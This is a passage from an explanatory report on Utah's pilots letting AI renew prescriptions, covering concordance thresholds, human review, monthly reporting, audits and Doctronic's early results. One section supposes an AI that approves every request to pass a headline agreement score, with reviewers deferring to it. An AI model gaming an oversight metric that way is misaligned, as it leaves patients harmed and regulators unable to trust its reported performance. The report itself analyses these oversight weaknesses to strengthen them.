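The summary counts requests, whereas Doctronic's contract counts patients. If Legion renews a month's supply at a time, a patient who joins early could account for several of the 250 requests, and repeat requests from patients who were fine the month before are easy to get right. The requests will also cover up to 15 drugs, or about 17 requests per drug if spread evenly. But sertraline and escitalopram are far more common than desvenlafaxine, so the AI could finish this stage having handled some drugs only two or three times. Utah now requires Doctronic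 to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medications but has announced no such change for Legion.

### Who reviews, and who decides that Legion has passed

The state's pages differ on who checks the AI's decisions. The summary with the thresholds requires "a licensed physician" for the first 250 requests, while the Utah Department of Commerce's page about Legion refers to "a licensed clinician". TechRepublic, which reported on the full agreement, wrote "a Utah-licensed clinician". "Clinician" could include a psychiatric nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. None of the three descriptions requires a psychiatrist or a reviewer from outside the company. Legion already employs psychiatric clinicians, so its own staff will probably do the reviews.

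A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing must approve them before anyone signs. The office states in its FAQ that a company in a refill pilot moves to the second phase only after it meets its benchmarks "and performs well against them", which leaves officials some room for judgment. Doctronic needs the office's approval to advance, and Legion probably does too, although the FAQ mentions the requirement only for Doctronic.

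The office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but it doesn't explain how a company gets moving again. Suppose clinicians disagree with Legion's AI on 5 of the first 250 requests. The agreement rate is then exactly 98%, and Legion needs more than 98%. If the state keeps a running total, Legion would pass with one more agreement, which brings the score to 246 out of 251, or 98.01%. If Legion instead has to start a new batch of 250, the miss could delay it by months.

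A low concordance score in the next 1,000 requests is harder to handle, because by then the AI is issuing renewals on its own. Holding Legion at this stage would only keep it from moving to monthly samples. The AI could still issue renewals before anyone checked them, unless officials intervened. Doctronic's contract lets the office demand a plan when the company fails to meet an obligation, and it voids the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But a low concordance score isn't clearly such a failure, and Legion's contract may differ.

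Utah has a stricter rule for its pilots with Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, in which AI assesses and treats patients. If a severe adverse event occurs, every case immediately goes back to human review. The office does not list that rule for the refill pilots.

### What 1,250 reviews can detect

The calculations here follow from the two thresholds and do not come from Utah or Legion.

Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests (246 out of 250 is 98.4%) and at most 9 in the next 1,000 (991 out of 1,000 is 99.1%). With such small numbers, luck has a large effect on the first result. Imagine that clinicians would agree with the AI at some fixed rate over many thousands of requests, and that the first 250 are a random draw from them:

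| Long-run concordance | Chance of passing the first 250 |
|---|---|
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |

So an AI that falls short of the standard has a fair chance of passing, and one that comfortably meets it fails about one time in nine. Retries make it more likely that a substandard AI will pass. An AI with a long-run rate of 97% would have about a 34% chance of passing at least once in three fresh batches of 250.

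The test on 1,000 requests is much harder to pass by luck. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 98% would pass less than 1% of the time. But it would produce about 20 disagreements during the test, and where it had wrongly approved a renewal, the patient might already have the tablets by the time a clinician reviewed the case. The state calls this review "intensive" but gives no deadline for it. A clinician who reviews a case the same afternoon can still phone the pharmacy, but after two weeks it is usually too late to prevent anything.

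Serious harm should be far rarer than disagreement, so 1,250 requests are a weak test for it. If one renewal in 1,000 led to serious harm, there would be about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^250) of at least one such case among the 250 renewals that clinicians check in advance. Over all 1,250 requests, the chance would rise to about 71%.

If none of the first 250 requests led to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 84, at 95% confidence. If none of all 1,250 requests led to harm, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 420. At that rate, a service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year would harm about 24 people each year.

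These figures hold only if someone notices the harm. A reviewer who reads the AI's record of a request shortly after the decision will not see a manic episode that starts three weeks later. Legion would have to hear about it from the patient, a pharmacist or another doctor.

Monthly sampling will detect fewer errors. Utah's public descriptions don't give the size of Legion's sample, but Doctronic's contract sets its sample at 5–10% of renewals, and the Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots require at least 10%. If clinicians review a random 5%, each bad approval has a 5% chance of being reviewed. With one bad approval a month, they would have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one in a year, or about 72% with a 10% sample. Legion's agreement also includes audits after incidents, according to TechRepublic, which could find errors that the sample misses, but only if someone reports the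 incident.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Most people who request a refill of an antidepressant they have taken for years should get it. When nearly every request should be approved, a program can score very well by approving all of them.

Suppose that only 4 of the first 250 requests should be refused, and that the reviewers judge every case correctly. Three imaginary programs would score as follows:

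| Program | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Concordance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 4 | 0 | 98.4% | Passes |
| Refuses the right 4 and 4 others | 0 | 4 | 98.4% | Passes |
| Refuses the right 4 and 5 others | 0 | 5 | 98.0% | Fails |

The program that approves everything passes without screening anyone. The most cautious program catches every unsuitable patient but fails because it also withholds approval from five people who should have had their tablets.

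This would cause no harm during the first 250 requests, because a clinician would block the four bad approvals. The higher threshold for the next 1,000 also gives some protection. If the same share of patients were unsuitable, a program that approved everything would be wrong 16 times in 1,000, score 98.4% and fail. It would pass only if 9 or fewer of the 1,000 requests should be refused. That is possible, because Legion's eligibility rules are meant to remove many unsuitable patients before the AI assesses them.

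Separate figures for approvals and refusals would reveal a program that approves everything. The most useful figure is the AI's refusal rate among requests the reviewers would refuse, which is 0 out of 4 for that program. With so few cases, this rate would be rough even for a good program, so the state would also need to look at the individual cases.

Doctronic has to report something close to this. Its contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, requires the numbers of requests the AI accepted and denied, and the rate at which physicians agreed with each kind of decision. Those figures would show if the AI had never denied a request. Legion's monthly reports must include "concordance rates with human physicians". The plural might mean separate rates for acceptances and denials, but the summary does not specify this, and the thresholds appear to apply to a single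 overall rate.

Clinicians may not check the AI's refusals. In its FAQ on the refill pilots, the Office of AI Policy says a physician will review "each refill the AI recommends" in the first phase, which, read literally, covers only approvals. Legion's summary refers to the first 250 requests, which suggests that refusals count too. If refusals don't count, the AI could turn away any number of suitable patients without lowering its score.

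A plain agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. One reviewer might disagree with the AI because the patient's last dose change was five weeks ago and the reviewer would have waited six. Another might disagree because the AI renewed an antidepressant for Tom, the imaginary patient who sleeps three hours a night and has spent his savings. Under the published thresholds, Legion's AI could miss mania in four of its first 250 patients and still advance.

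Utah has already used two remedies for this problem. Doctronic has graded its disagreements by medical risk on a published scale, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In the Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots, a company can apply to leave the first stage only with "zero missed hard stops". Hard stops are warning signs that require sending the patient to a human. The required concordance in these pilots is lower, at 95%.

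Legion's AI also has hard stops. The public summary of its agreement doesn't list a perfect record on them as a condition for advancing, or mention any grading of disagreements. Adding both rules would put little burden on Legion if its AI is as conservative as the company describes.

How Utah counts escalated cases could also decide whether Legion passes. Suppose the AI escalates 50 of the first 250 requests to a clinician and decides the other 200 itself, and reviewers disagree with 4 of those decisions. If the state leaves out the escalated cases, reviewers agree with 196 of the 200 decisions, or 98.0%, and Legion fails. If the state counts each escalation as an agreement, the score is 246 out of 250, or 98.4%, and Legion passes.

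It is unclear from the summary of Legion's agreement whether escalated requests count toward the agreement rates. Under Doctronic's contract, the reported rates include escalated requests that physicians reviewed, but those rates cover acceptances and denials, and an escalated request is not obviously either. Leaving escalations out seems better because the rates would then exclude cases the AI didn't decide, while still being higher if the AI escalated requests it would probably have got wrong.

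### How independent the reviews are

All of this assumes that the reviewers reach their own conclusions. People who check a machine's suggestion tend to go along with it, even when they would have decided differently on their own, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Reviewers checking renewals are prone to the second mistake, since they might read 60 unremarkable requests in a row before reaching one that should be refused.

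Even a moderate bias could let a poor system meet the threshold. Suppose Legion's AI wrongly approves 10 of the first 250 requests. If reviewers catch all 10, the score is 96% and Legion fails. If they catch 4 and go along with the other 6, the score is 98.4% and Legion passes. Six patients would also get renewals they should not have had, which human review at this stage is supposed to prevent.

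The strength of the check depends on how Legion sets up the review. A clinician who reads the patient's answers and records a decision before seeing the AI's gives an independent opinion, which is a much stronger check than clicking to confirm an "approve" already shown at the top of the screen. Utah's public descriptions do not specify when clinicians see the AI's decision.

The reviewers may also have reasons to agree with the AI. If they work for Legion, they know that a fifth disagreement in the first 250 requests would stop their employer from moving forward. Among the next 1,000, disagreeing means telling the company that it has already sent out a prescription it shouldn't have. Most clinicians would still speak up about a patient in danger. The pressure matters more in borderline cases, and because only four disagreements are allowed, a few such cases could change the result.

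Even an unbiased reviewer can miss an error if the AI didn't collect the right information. If the AI never asked Tom about his sleep or spending, any psychiatrist reading its record would probably approve the renewal, and the case would count as an agreement. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to notice the missing questions or speak to Tom. Doctronic's reviewers have to judge the quality of the symptom assessment as well as the decision. Legion's may have a similar duty, but the public descriptions don't mention one.

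Measuring how often human reviewers agree with each other would help to interpret Legion's score. If two psychiatrists working separately disagreed on 5% of renewal requests, an AI as good as either of them would differ from its reviewer about 12 times in 250 and almost certainly fail. If Legion's AI scored 99% under those conditions, the most likely explanation would be that its reviewers were following the AI. A score of 99% would be believable if psychiatrists agreed with each other 99.5% of the time, though it would be slightly below the human rate.

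In its description of the application process, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measurement of how often human reviewers disagree with each other. It also expects companies to describe in general terms the cases on which a reviewer and the AI differed. It is unclear whether these expectations apply to Legion, which signed its agreement in March.

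The Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots require two independent physicians to approve each of the AI's prescriptions in the first stage. This can also produce the human comparison, and the second physician may catch what the first missed. Legion's published terms mention only one reviewer per request. Legion's threshold is 98%, compared with 95% in the other two pilots, but a 95% score from two physicians who decide separately could be better evidence than a 98% score from one who has already seen the AI's answer.

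Utah could also ask Legion to mix made-up requests into the queue, each with a deliberate error in the AI's recommendation, and count how many of the errors the reviewers catch. Twenty cases would be enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

Even careful and independent reviewers may set a modest standard. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged that covering clinicians often give renewals little individual review. If Legion's reviewers do the same, high concordance would show that the AI renews prescriptions much as a busy clinician does. Utah might reasonably accept that as a minimum, since patients already receive this level of care. But concordance would not show whether the AI's decisions are good for patients. The state would have to judge that from complaints, relapses and side effects.

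### Testing before Utah signed

Legion has not announced any pre-agreement tests of its renewal AI on real or simulated patients, and the state's public pages about the company don't list any. Legion may have described tests in its proposal to the state or run some privately.

The Office of AI Policy does ask applicants for evidence of this kind. It asks companies that use generative AI to let officials try to make the product fail, a practice known as red-teaming, and to submit the list of cases from their own red-teaming. The office has not published results from any such exercise with Legion, and it is unclear whether the current procedure was in place when Legion applied.

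Doctronic's proposal did cite a study, which compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. But Doctronic's own staff took part in the study, and it assessed diagnoses and treatment plans, not decisions about whether a patient should stay on a drug.

Testing the AI on simulated patients in advance could cover much of what the staged reviews will miss. If one request in 500 came from a patient with signs of mania, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 250 did, and Legion could pass review without its AI ever having handled such a case. A developer can simulate 200 cases of mania in an afternoon, some obvious and some subtle, with patients describing their symptoms in different ways. The same method works for suicidal thoughts, a hidden pregnancy or a patient who lies about a recent change of dose. Simulated patients are simpler than real ones,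 so passing these tests would not prove that the AI is safe, but failing them would reveal a fault before anyone was at risk.

Health Tech World reported that Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, argued in the spring for "more rigorous testing" before patients are asked to trust such a system. The delay since then has given Legion about eight months to do such testing. In December, when the company announced its funding and its plans for Utah, Constantin reported the review of the first 250 requests but no test results.

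## What must Legion report each month, and what can Utah do about it?

Legion Health must report to the Office of AI Policy each month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with the AI, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes. The office has a legal duty to audit the company and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But most of what officials know about the service will come from Legion, which can't report harm it doesn't know about.

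### What the report must contain

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists those items in its summary of the agreement, and TechRepublic took the same list from the full text. Neither defines the terms, so an "adverse outcome" could mean only a death or a hospital stay, or it could include a week of nausea.

Doctronic's contract has a more detailed reporting section, which may resemble Legion's. According to the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes, Doctronic's monthly reports must also include:

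- trends or observations from the company's own physicians
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful uses of the AI, without details that identify the patient
- impact analyses and technology assessments, which the reporting section does not define
- any other relevant information the office requests

Doctronic must also report its results against the benchmarks for each review phase. Within 30 days after the agreement ends, it must send the office a final written report covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits. If Legion has the same duty and its term ends in mid-March 2027, its final report would be due by mid-April. An extension would presumably delay that by a year.

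The physicians' observations and the excerpts could be more useful than the totals. Suppose the AI asks patients how they are sleeping and accepts "fine" as an answer. The acceptance and denial figures would look normal, but a physician who had read 50 of these conversations could point out the weakness, and officials could see it in the excerpts. If the company chooses which conversations to excerpt, though, officials have to trust that the sample is random, so it would be safer for officials to pick the case numbers.

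The state may also receive different data from what a published contract specifies. Doctronic's obligations apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". About three months after Doctronic's service opened, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that it and Doctronic had agreed to change the data collection. Doctronic would supply the main safety figures first and figures on costs and public health later. That order is reasonable, but the contract did not show the change. Legion and the state could make a similar arrangement.

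### What the figures can miss

| Figure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals accepted | How fast the service is growing | How many patients are behind the total, and whether they take the tablets |
| Renewals denied | An AI that almost never refuses, or a sudden change after a software update | People who give up partway, or who try again with different answers |
| Concordance | Decisions a physician would have made differently from the same record | Problems that the record doesn't show |
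| Complaints | Delays, billing errors and wrong prescriptions | Patients who leave without complaining |
| Adverse health outcomes | Harm that somebody connects with a renewal and reports | Harm that Legion never hears about |

Repeat attempts are a particular problem for the first two figures. Tom, the imaginary patient with signs of mania, might tell the AI on Monday that he sleeps three hours a night, and the AI would send his case to a clinician. If he started again on Tuesday and claimed to sleep eight hours, he might get his renewal. Legion would count that as another acceptance, and the monthly total would not link it to Monday's answers. A count of patients who reapply soon after a referral would reveal these repeat attempts.

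The public list of what Legion must report has no separate item for escalations or for how long patients wait after one. Officials consider escalation figures important enough that the Utah Department of Commerce invited the Medical Licensing Board to review Doctronic's. For Legion, the waiting time matters as much as the count, because the state can't tell whether urgent cases reach a clinician's queue by the agreed deadline without measuring the wait.

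Concordance becomes harder to interpret once Legion moves to monthly sampling. Suppose Legion handles 400 renewals a month and clinicians review 5% of them, the low end of Doctronic's range. With only 20 cases reviewed, a single disagreement lowers the month's score from 100% to 95%. If the AI's true rate of agreement fell from 99% to 95%, there would still be about a 36% chance of a perfect score that month (0.95^20). Officials would need to combine several months of reviews to detect the decline, and patients would be getting worse decisions in the meantime.

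The number of adverse outcomes is the most important figure, and the one Legion is least able to supply. Doctronic has to report an adverse outcome only if it results from a renewal by the AI and the company "becomes aware" of it. Suppose Maria, the invented patient on sertraline, becomes depressed again two months after a renewal. Her family doctor switches her to a different drug, and she cancels her subscription. Legion sees only the cancellation, so its reports would show one accepted renewal, perhaps one agreement between the AI and a physician, and no complaint or adverse outcome.

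Even if Legion learned of the relapse, it might not know whether to count it. Some people relapse while taking an antidepressant as prescribed, and Maria might have relapsed under any doctor's care. The state can't tell from a monthly list of incidents whether AI renewals cause extra relapses. It would have to compare Legion's patients with similar people who renew through a clinician.

Legion could learn more about how patients do after a renewal by contacting every patient a few weeks later and asking about mood, side effects and hospital visits. It could also follow up with people who cancel, since some of them may have done badly. A clinician may also catch a relapse at the required check-in, but that clinician might work elsewhere and have no reason to tell Legion.

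### Who checks Legion's numbers

Legion will produce nearly all of the required data. Its software will record the AI's decisions, its clinicians will probably do the reviews, and many complaints will go to its support staff. This is normal for a regulated business and doesn't mean the figures will be wrong, but a mistake in Legion's records would pass into the state's unless somebody looked for it.

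The Utah Legislature's act requires the office to "perform regular audits" of how a company uses its AI while an agreement is in force. The act doesn't specify how often, so one audit a year might be enough. It uses the definition of an audit in Utah's public records law, which covers a systematic examination of records or procedures. Officials could probably meet that standard without having a doctor review any patient's case again.

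The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it verifies companies' key figures "rather than accepting them", starting with safety, but it does not describe how. An auditor could compare Legion's count of renewals with the prescriptions that pharmacies received, check that every denied request appears in the total, or have an independent psychiatrist review a batch of old cases. These checks would catch different kinds of errors, but none would find Maria's relapse, because it isn't in Legion's records.

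Utah has used outsiders to check Doctronic's pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists "third-party validation of reported data" among enhancements to the pilot and mentions that an independent evaluation has begun. Officials probably added the validation after the pilot started, since the slides list it as an enhancement, and they could do the same for Legion.

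It is unclear whether outside evaluators will review Legion's AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 5 October 2026) reports that the Utah Department of Commerce has announced partnerships with third-party evaluators. According to the office's FAQ, auditing firms and academic health organizations read anonymized decision logs and try to break the AI's safeguards in the Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots. The FAQ lists no such audits for the refill pilots. Legion's agreement predates these partnerships and pilots. Its AI will renew drugs for depression, so it seems odd to give it less outside scrutiny than an AI that prescribes acne cream.

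The office may also have trouble finding the time. In the same slides, officials asked the board to help them evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Each one they accept will add a company to audit and a monthly report to read.

Patients and pharmacists can give information directly to the state. The office takes general concerns by email and says it uses patients' first-hand accounts in its audits. Complaints about a licensed clinician go to the Division of Professional Licensing, and complaints about deceptive business practices go to the Division of Consumer Protection. Before its AI discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell each user that they have the right to complain to the office, and a similar notice from Legion would help. Because complaints go to three places, officials could miss a pattern unless the agencies share what they receive.

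### What Utah can do about a problem

Under Doctronic's contract, the office's mildest response is to request extra data in any monthly report. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the office can require more comprehensive reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement is void. The clause sets no deadline for the plan and doesn't require the company to stop issuing renewals while it writes one.

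Officials don't have to wait for that process. Doctronic must also follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office", which gives the state broad power. If Legion's contract has the same wording, officials could order the company to resume having a clinician check every renewal in advance, even after it had passed its first 250 requests. They could also tell it to stop renewing one drug or to add a screening question about sleep. The state has already tightened the Doctronic pilot while it was running, for example by strengthening its requirements on health records and continuity of care.

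Utah's strongest power is to end the agreement. The act lets the office end any agreement "at any time and for any reason", and the company has no property right to stay in the program, so officials don't need to prove that the AI harmed anyone. Under Doctronic's contract, the protection stops when the company receives notice. The company can also leave at any time.

If a company breaks the law or its agreement, the state may immediately remove it from the program. The company then loses its exception and is subject to all applicable civil and criminal penalties.

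Only the office can terminate an agreement. Neither the act nor the termination clause in Doctronic's contract lets the Division of Professional Licensing do so by itself. The Medical Licensing Board can only ask the state to act. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and the heads of the office and the division refused the next day.

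Their reason was that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision before the prescription went out. That reason would also cover Legion's first 250 requests, but it would no longer apply once the AI could send renewals to a pharmacy by itself. Officials have not said publicly what would lead them to stop a pilot at that point, including whether one suicide, a run of missed manic episodes or two late reports would be enough.

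Monthly reporting could delay Utah's response to a problem. Suppose a software update on 1 February causes the AI to miss signs of mania, and Legion files its February report on 7 March. At 100 renewals a week, the AI would have handled about 500 before officials saw the figures, which might look normal. Companies in the Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The public descriptions of Legion's agreement include no such deadline. Doctronic's contract requires the company to report complaints and adverse outcomes but gives no number of days. A 24-hour rule would be a small burden on Legion if serious events are as rare as it expects.

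### What the public can see

The office publishes each signed agreement along with its date, its length and the relief it grants, so anyone can look up which figures Legion has to supply. The figures themselves are harder to see because the office doesn't promise to publish the monthly reports.

The state has published some of Doctronic's results. The office's page on that pilot has a section for report summaries, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a data sheet the state later released on the first five months. In May 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's page about Legion had no section for summaries, but there was nothing to summarize yet. Officials also choose what a summary includes. According to TechRepublic, a JAMA Health Forum analysis of the Doctronic pilot called for public performance reporting and independent evaluation.

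People who want more information can file a request under Utah's public records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act. Doctronic's contract states that the office may have to disclose records it holds, which would include monthly reports. But the office treats the company's application as a protected record. The proposal attached to the contract is public, but supporting material, such as a list of cases in which testers made the AI fail, could stay confidential. The law also lets businesses claim protection for trade secrets, so Legion could try to keep its exact screening questions out of a released report.

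The Medical Licensing Board's meetings are another source, since they are open and the board publishes its minutes. Officials have offered to show the board Doctronic's figures, and if they do the same with Legion's, the public could hear them there first.

### Whether Legion has filed anything yet

Legion had not yet opened the service when Constantin wrote about it on 2 December, so it had probably not filed any monthly reports on patients. The state has not published any report from Legion.

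Legion could still have filed reports without patient data. According to the office's FAQ, which covers Legion by name, every company in the program files monthly reports. If that duty began when Legion signed in mid-March, it would have had to file about eight reports by December, all showing zero renewals.

Doctronic's case suggests that the office counts from the launch rather than the signing. About three months after Doctronic's service launched, the office had received two monthly reports, which it described as substantially compliant. If reports had been due from the signing in October 2025, the office should have had four or five by then. A records request would settle the question for Legion and might also show whether officials asked the company about its testing or its reasons for the delay.

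The office must also submit a public report to the Legislature before 30 November each year, covering the sandbox's findings, participation and outcomes. H.B. 320 added a requirement that the report cover the agreements the office has signed. The office's 2024 report had listed its agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot, before this was required.

The 2026 report should therefore mention Legion, at least as a company with a signed agreement. It is unclear whether the office has published that report or what it says about the delay. It can't include results from Legion's Utah patients, because there were none before the deadline. The next report is due by late November 2027, about eight months after Legion's first term probably ends. Unless officials release figures earlier, lawmakers will have none from Legion during their 2027 session.

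## What has Utah learned from Doctronic, the first refill pilot?

Doctronic runs the only AI refill pilot in Utah with published results. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended, and as of spring 2026 nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But a physician checked each of those renewals before it reached a pharmacy. Utah therefore still has no published evidence about AI that sends renewals without this check, as both Doctronic and Legion Health eventually want theirs to do.

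### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The agreement's formulary, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes, has 192 entries, while Legion's has 15 drugs. Most of Doctronic's entries are long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, but the list also includes birth control, vitamins and ibuprofen.

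Doctronic's original list also includes antidepressants. It covers 11 of the 13 drugs that TechRepublic named for Legion, all but mirtazapine and trazodone. So Utah had already agreed to let an AI renew psychiatric drugs before it signed with Legion. The published results combine all of Doctronic's drugs, which makes them less useful for judging Legion than separate figures for antidepressants would be.

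Doctronic's patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or label, much as Legion's will. Doctronic's AI then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records between prescribers and pharmacies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must send the case to a clinician. This helps when a patient photographs an old bottle after their doctor has changed the dose. The AI also asks about side effects, other drugs and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.

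Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-CEO, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their usual doctors about a renewal. But Doctronic reports each renewal to the Surescripts network, where doctors can find it if their records systems are connected.

### The study behind the proposal

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was its study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The proposal does not include how often they judged the clinician's superior.

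The AI and the clinician named different illnesses in about 95 of the 500 cases, but their treatment plans failed to align in only about 4. So in at least 91 cases, they agreed on treatment despite naming different illnesses. Many minor illnesses call for the same rest and painkillers, but the study may also have used a loose standard for counting treatment plans as aligned.

Even a stricter study of urgent care would be weak evidence about renewals, because in a renewal the AI has to find out whether anything has changed since the last prescription. An AI that is excellent at recognizing sore throats could still miss that a patient's kidneys have been failing since the patient started a blood pressure drug.

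The Utah Department of Commerce drew a similar distinction in its policy memorandum of 6 May 2026, which compared the information available in different kinds of care. The department concluded that a patient's long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is the work Doctronic's AI does. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. According to TechRepublic, the analysis also pointed to the limited evidence from before the launch.

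### The first five months

The state gave its first public update about three months after the service opened. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated each disagreement between its AI and a clinician as "no risk," "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside security testers found that the service might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

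In May the state published a data sheet covering five months. The percentages below come from TechTarget's account of it, converted here into numbers per 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewal: 72 | Renewal was appropriate: about 66 |
| | More information needed first: about 6 |
| Escalated to a physician: 28 | Escalation was appropriate: about 19 |
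| | Escalation was overly cautious: about 9 |

The reviewer therefore agreed with the AI on about 85 of every 100 requests. In most of the other 15, the AI was too careful, which takes more of patients' time but is unlikely to hurt them. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

In the six cases that matter more for safety, a physician wanted more information, often something like a laboratory result. Doctronic sent these cases to a second physician, who usually thought the first was too demanding. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals.

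That 97% is a generous measure because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements. For example, if the AI recommends 100 renewals, the first physician questions 9, and a second physician clears 6 of those, the score rises from 91% to 97%. The second physician doesn't review the other 91, so the second review can only raise the score.

The same problem affects a claim in the state's slides for the Medical Licensing Board that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This may be true, but the state could not have established it from second opinions on disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest.

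Legion's agreement requires a better result than either figure. If Legion's reviewers questioned 9% of decisions, as Doctronic's did, they would disagree with about 22 of the first 250, and the limit is 4. Legion may do better because its list is short and excludes drugs that need new laboratory work, a common reason for reviewers to hesitate. The result could also depend on whether Utah counts a request for more information as a disagreement.

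Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare noted. If, for example, reviewers had checked 200 recommended renewals and agreed with 182, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The state has since started an independent review.

The absence of serious incidents is reassuring about the service as it operated, with physicians checking everything. A physician could have stopped a dangerous renewal, so a bad recommendation from the AI would probably have led to a disagreement instead of an injury. The risk ratings are better evidence about the AI itself, and they suggest that its disputed recommendations mostly carried little risk. But Doctronic supplied those ratings, and the sample was small enough that a rare, serious error might not have appeared.

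Utah has even less evidence of the pilot's benefits. When the state announced the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients got their drugs on time and kept taking them, along with patient satisfaction, safety, workflow and costs. In its spring update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. People had told the office they liked getting an answer at any hour and in languages other than English, and some pharmacists found the service convenient.

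Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients renewing a second or third drug almost immediately. That suggests people find the service easy to use, but it doesn't show that they miss fewer doses than they would without it. The people who choose an AI service may also differ from other patients, a problem the state acknowledged in its May memorandum.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

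The Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had opened to patients. Eleven of the board's 14 members, eight physicians and three physician assistants, signed the letter of 20 April 2026 calling for an immediate suspension. Judging by the members listed in the board's later minutes, the other three were one physician and the two members who represent the public.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board rejected the idea that renewing a prescription is routine. Its members wrote that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment "for months or years".

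They also objected to how the pilot began, saying people with medical backgrounds should review every proposal before it starts. They accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to patients. They said they supported exploring AI in medicine and offered to help the office do it safely. They did not allege in the letter that the pilot had harmed anyone, or mention that physicians were still checking every renewal.

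Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd, who head the two agencies, refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, they wrote that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every decision. They added that the AI had to make a full medical assessment in every phase and hand complex cases to a physician, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome.

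In a footnote, Steinagel and Boyd rebuked the board for how it had acted. They wrote that under Utah's open meetings law, such letters may come only out of public meetings.

Their reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger that April, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, that an AI should not take over the decision, because the safeguard they relied on disappears in the second phase. They also did not dispute that the board had heard about the pilot too late. They pointed out that Boyd had explained it at a board meeting in March, but by then it had been running for about two months. In its proposal, which the state accepted in October 2025, Doctronic had promised to share performance results with "the state medical board".

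The board fixed the procedural problem by unanimously ratifying the letter at an open meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two public members, Grant Madsen and Rachel MacKay, attended and explained why they had not signed, but the minutes do not record their reasons. Members also agreed to hold a joint meeting with the Office of AI Policy.

At that meeting, on 18 June, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said that its guidance covered AI as a tool to assist clinicians but not AI working autonomously. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day. Members then discussed setting up a working group, which the state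 has since confirmed.

Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also sided with the board, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

### What the state changed

Utah never suspended the pilot, but it made the first phase harder to complete. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the 250-prescription requirement now applies to each group of medications instead of the whole list, and each group advances separately.

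The office's FAQ does not define the groups. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and "Mental Health and Brain Health". If those are the groups, Doctronic needs 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per group, to move its whole list forward. Counting by group is an improvement because under the old rule the AI could have qualified mostly on blood pressure pills, then started renewing blood thinners before a physician had reviewed any of those renewals. Within a group, though, a few common drugs could still account for most of the 250.

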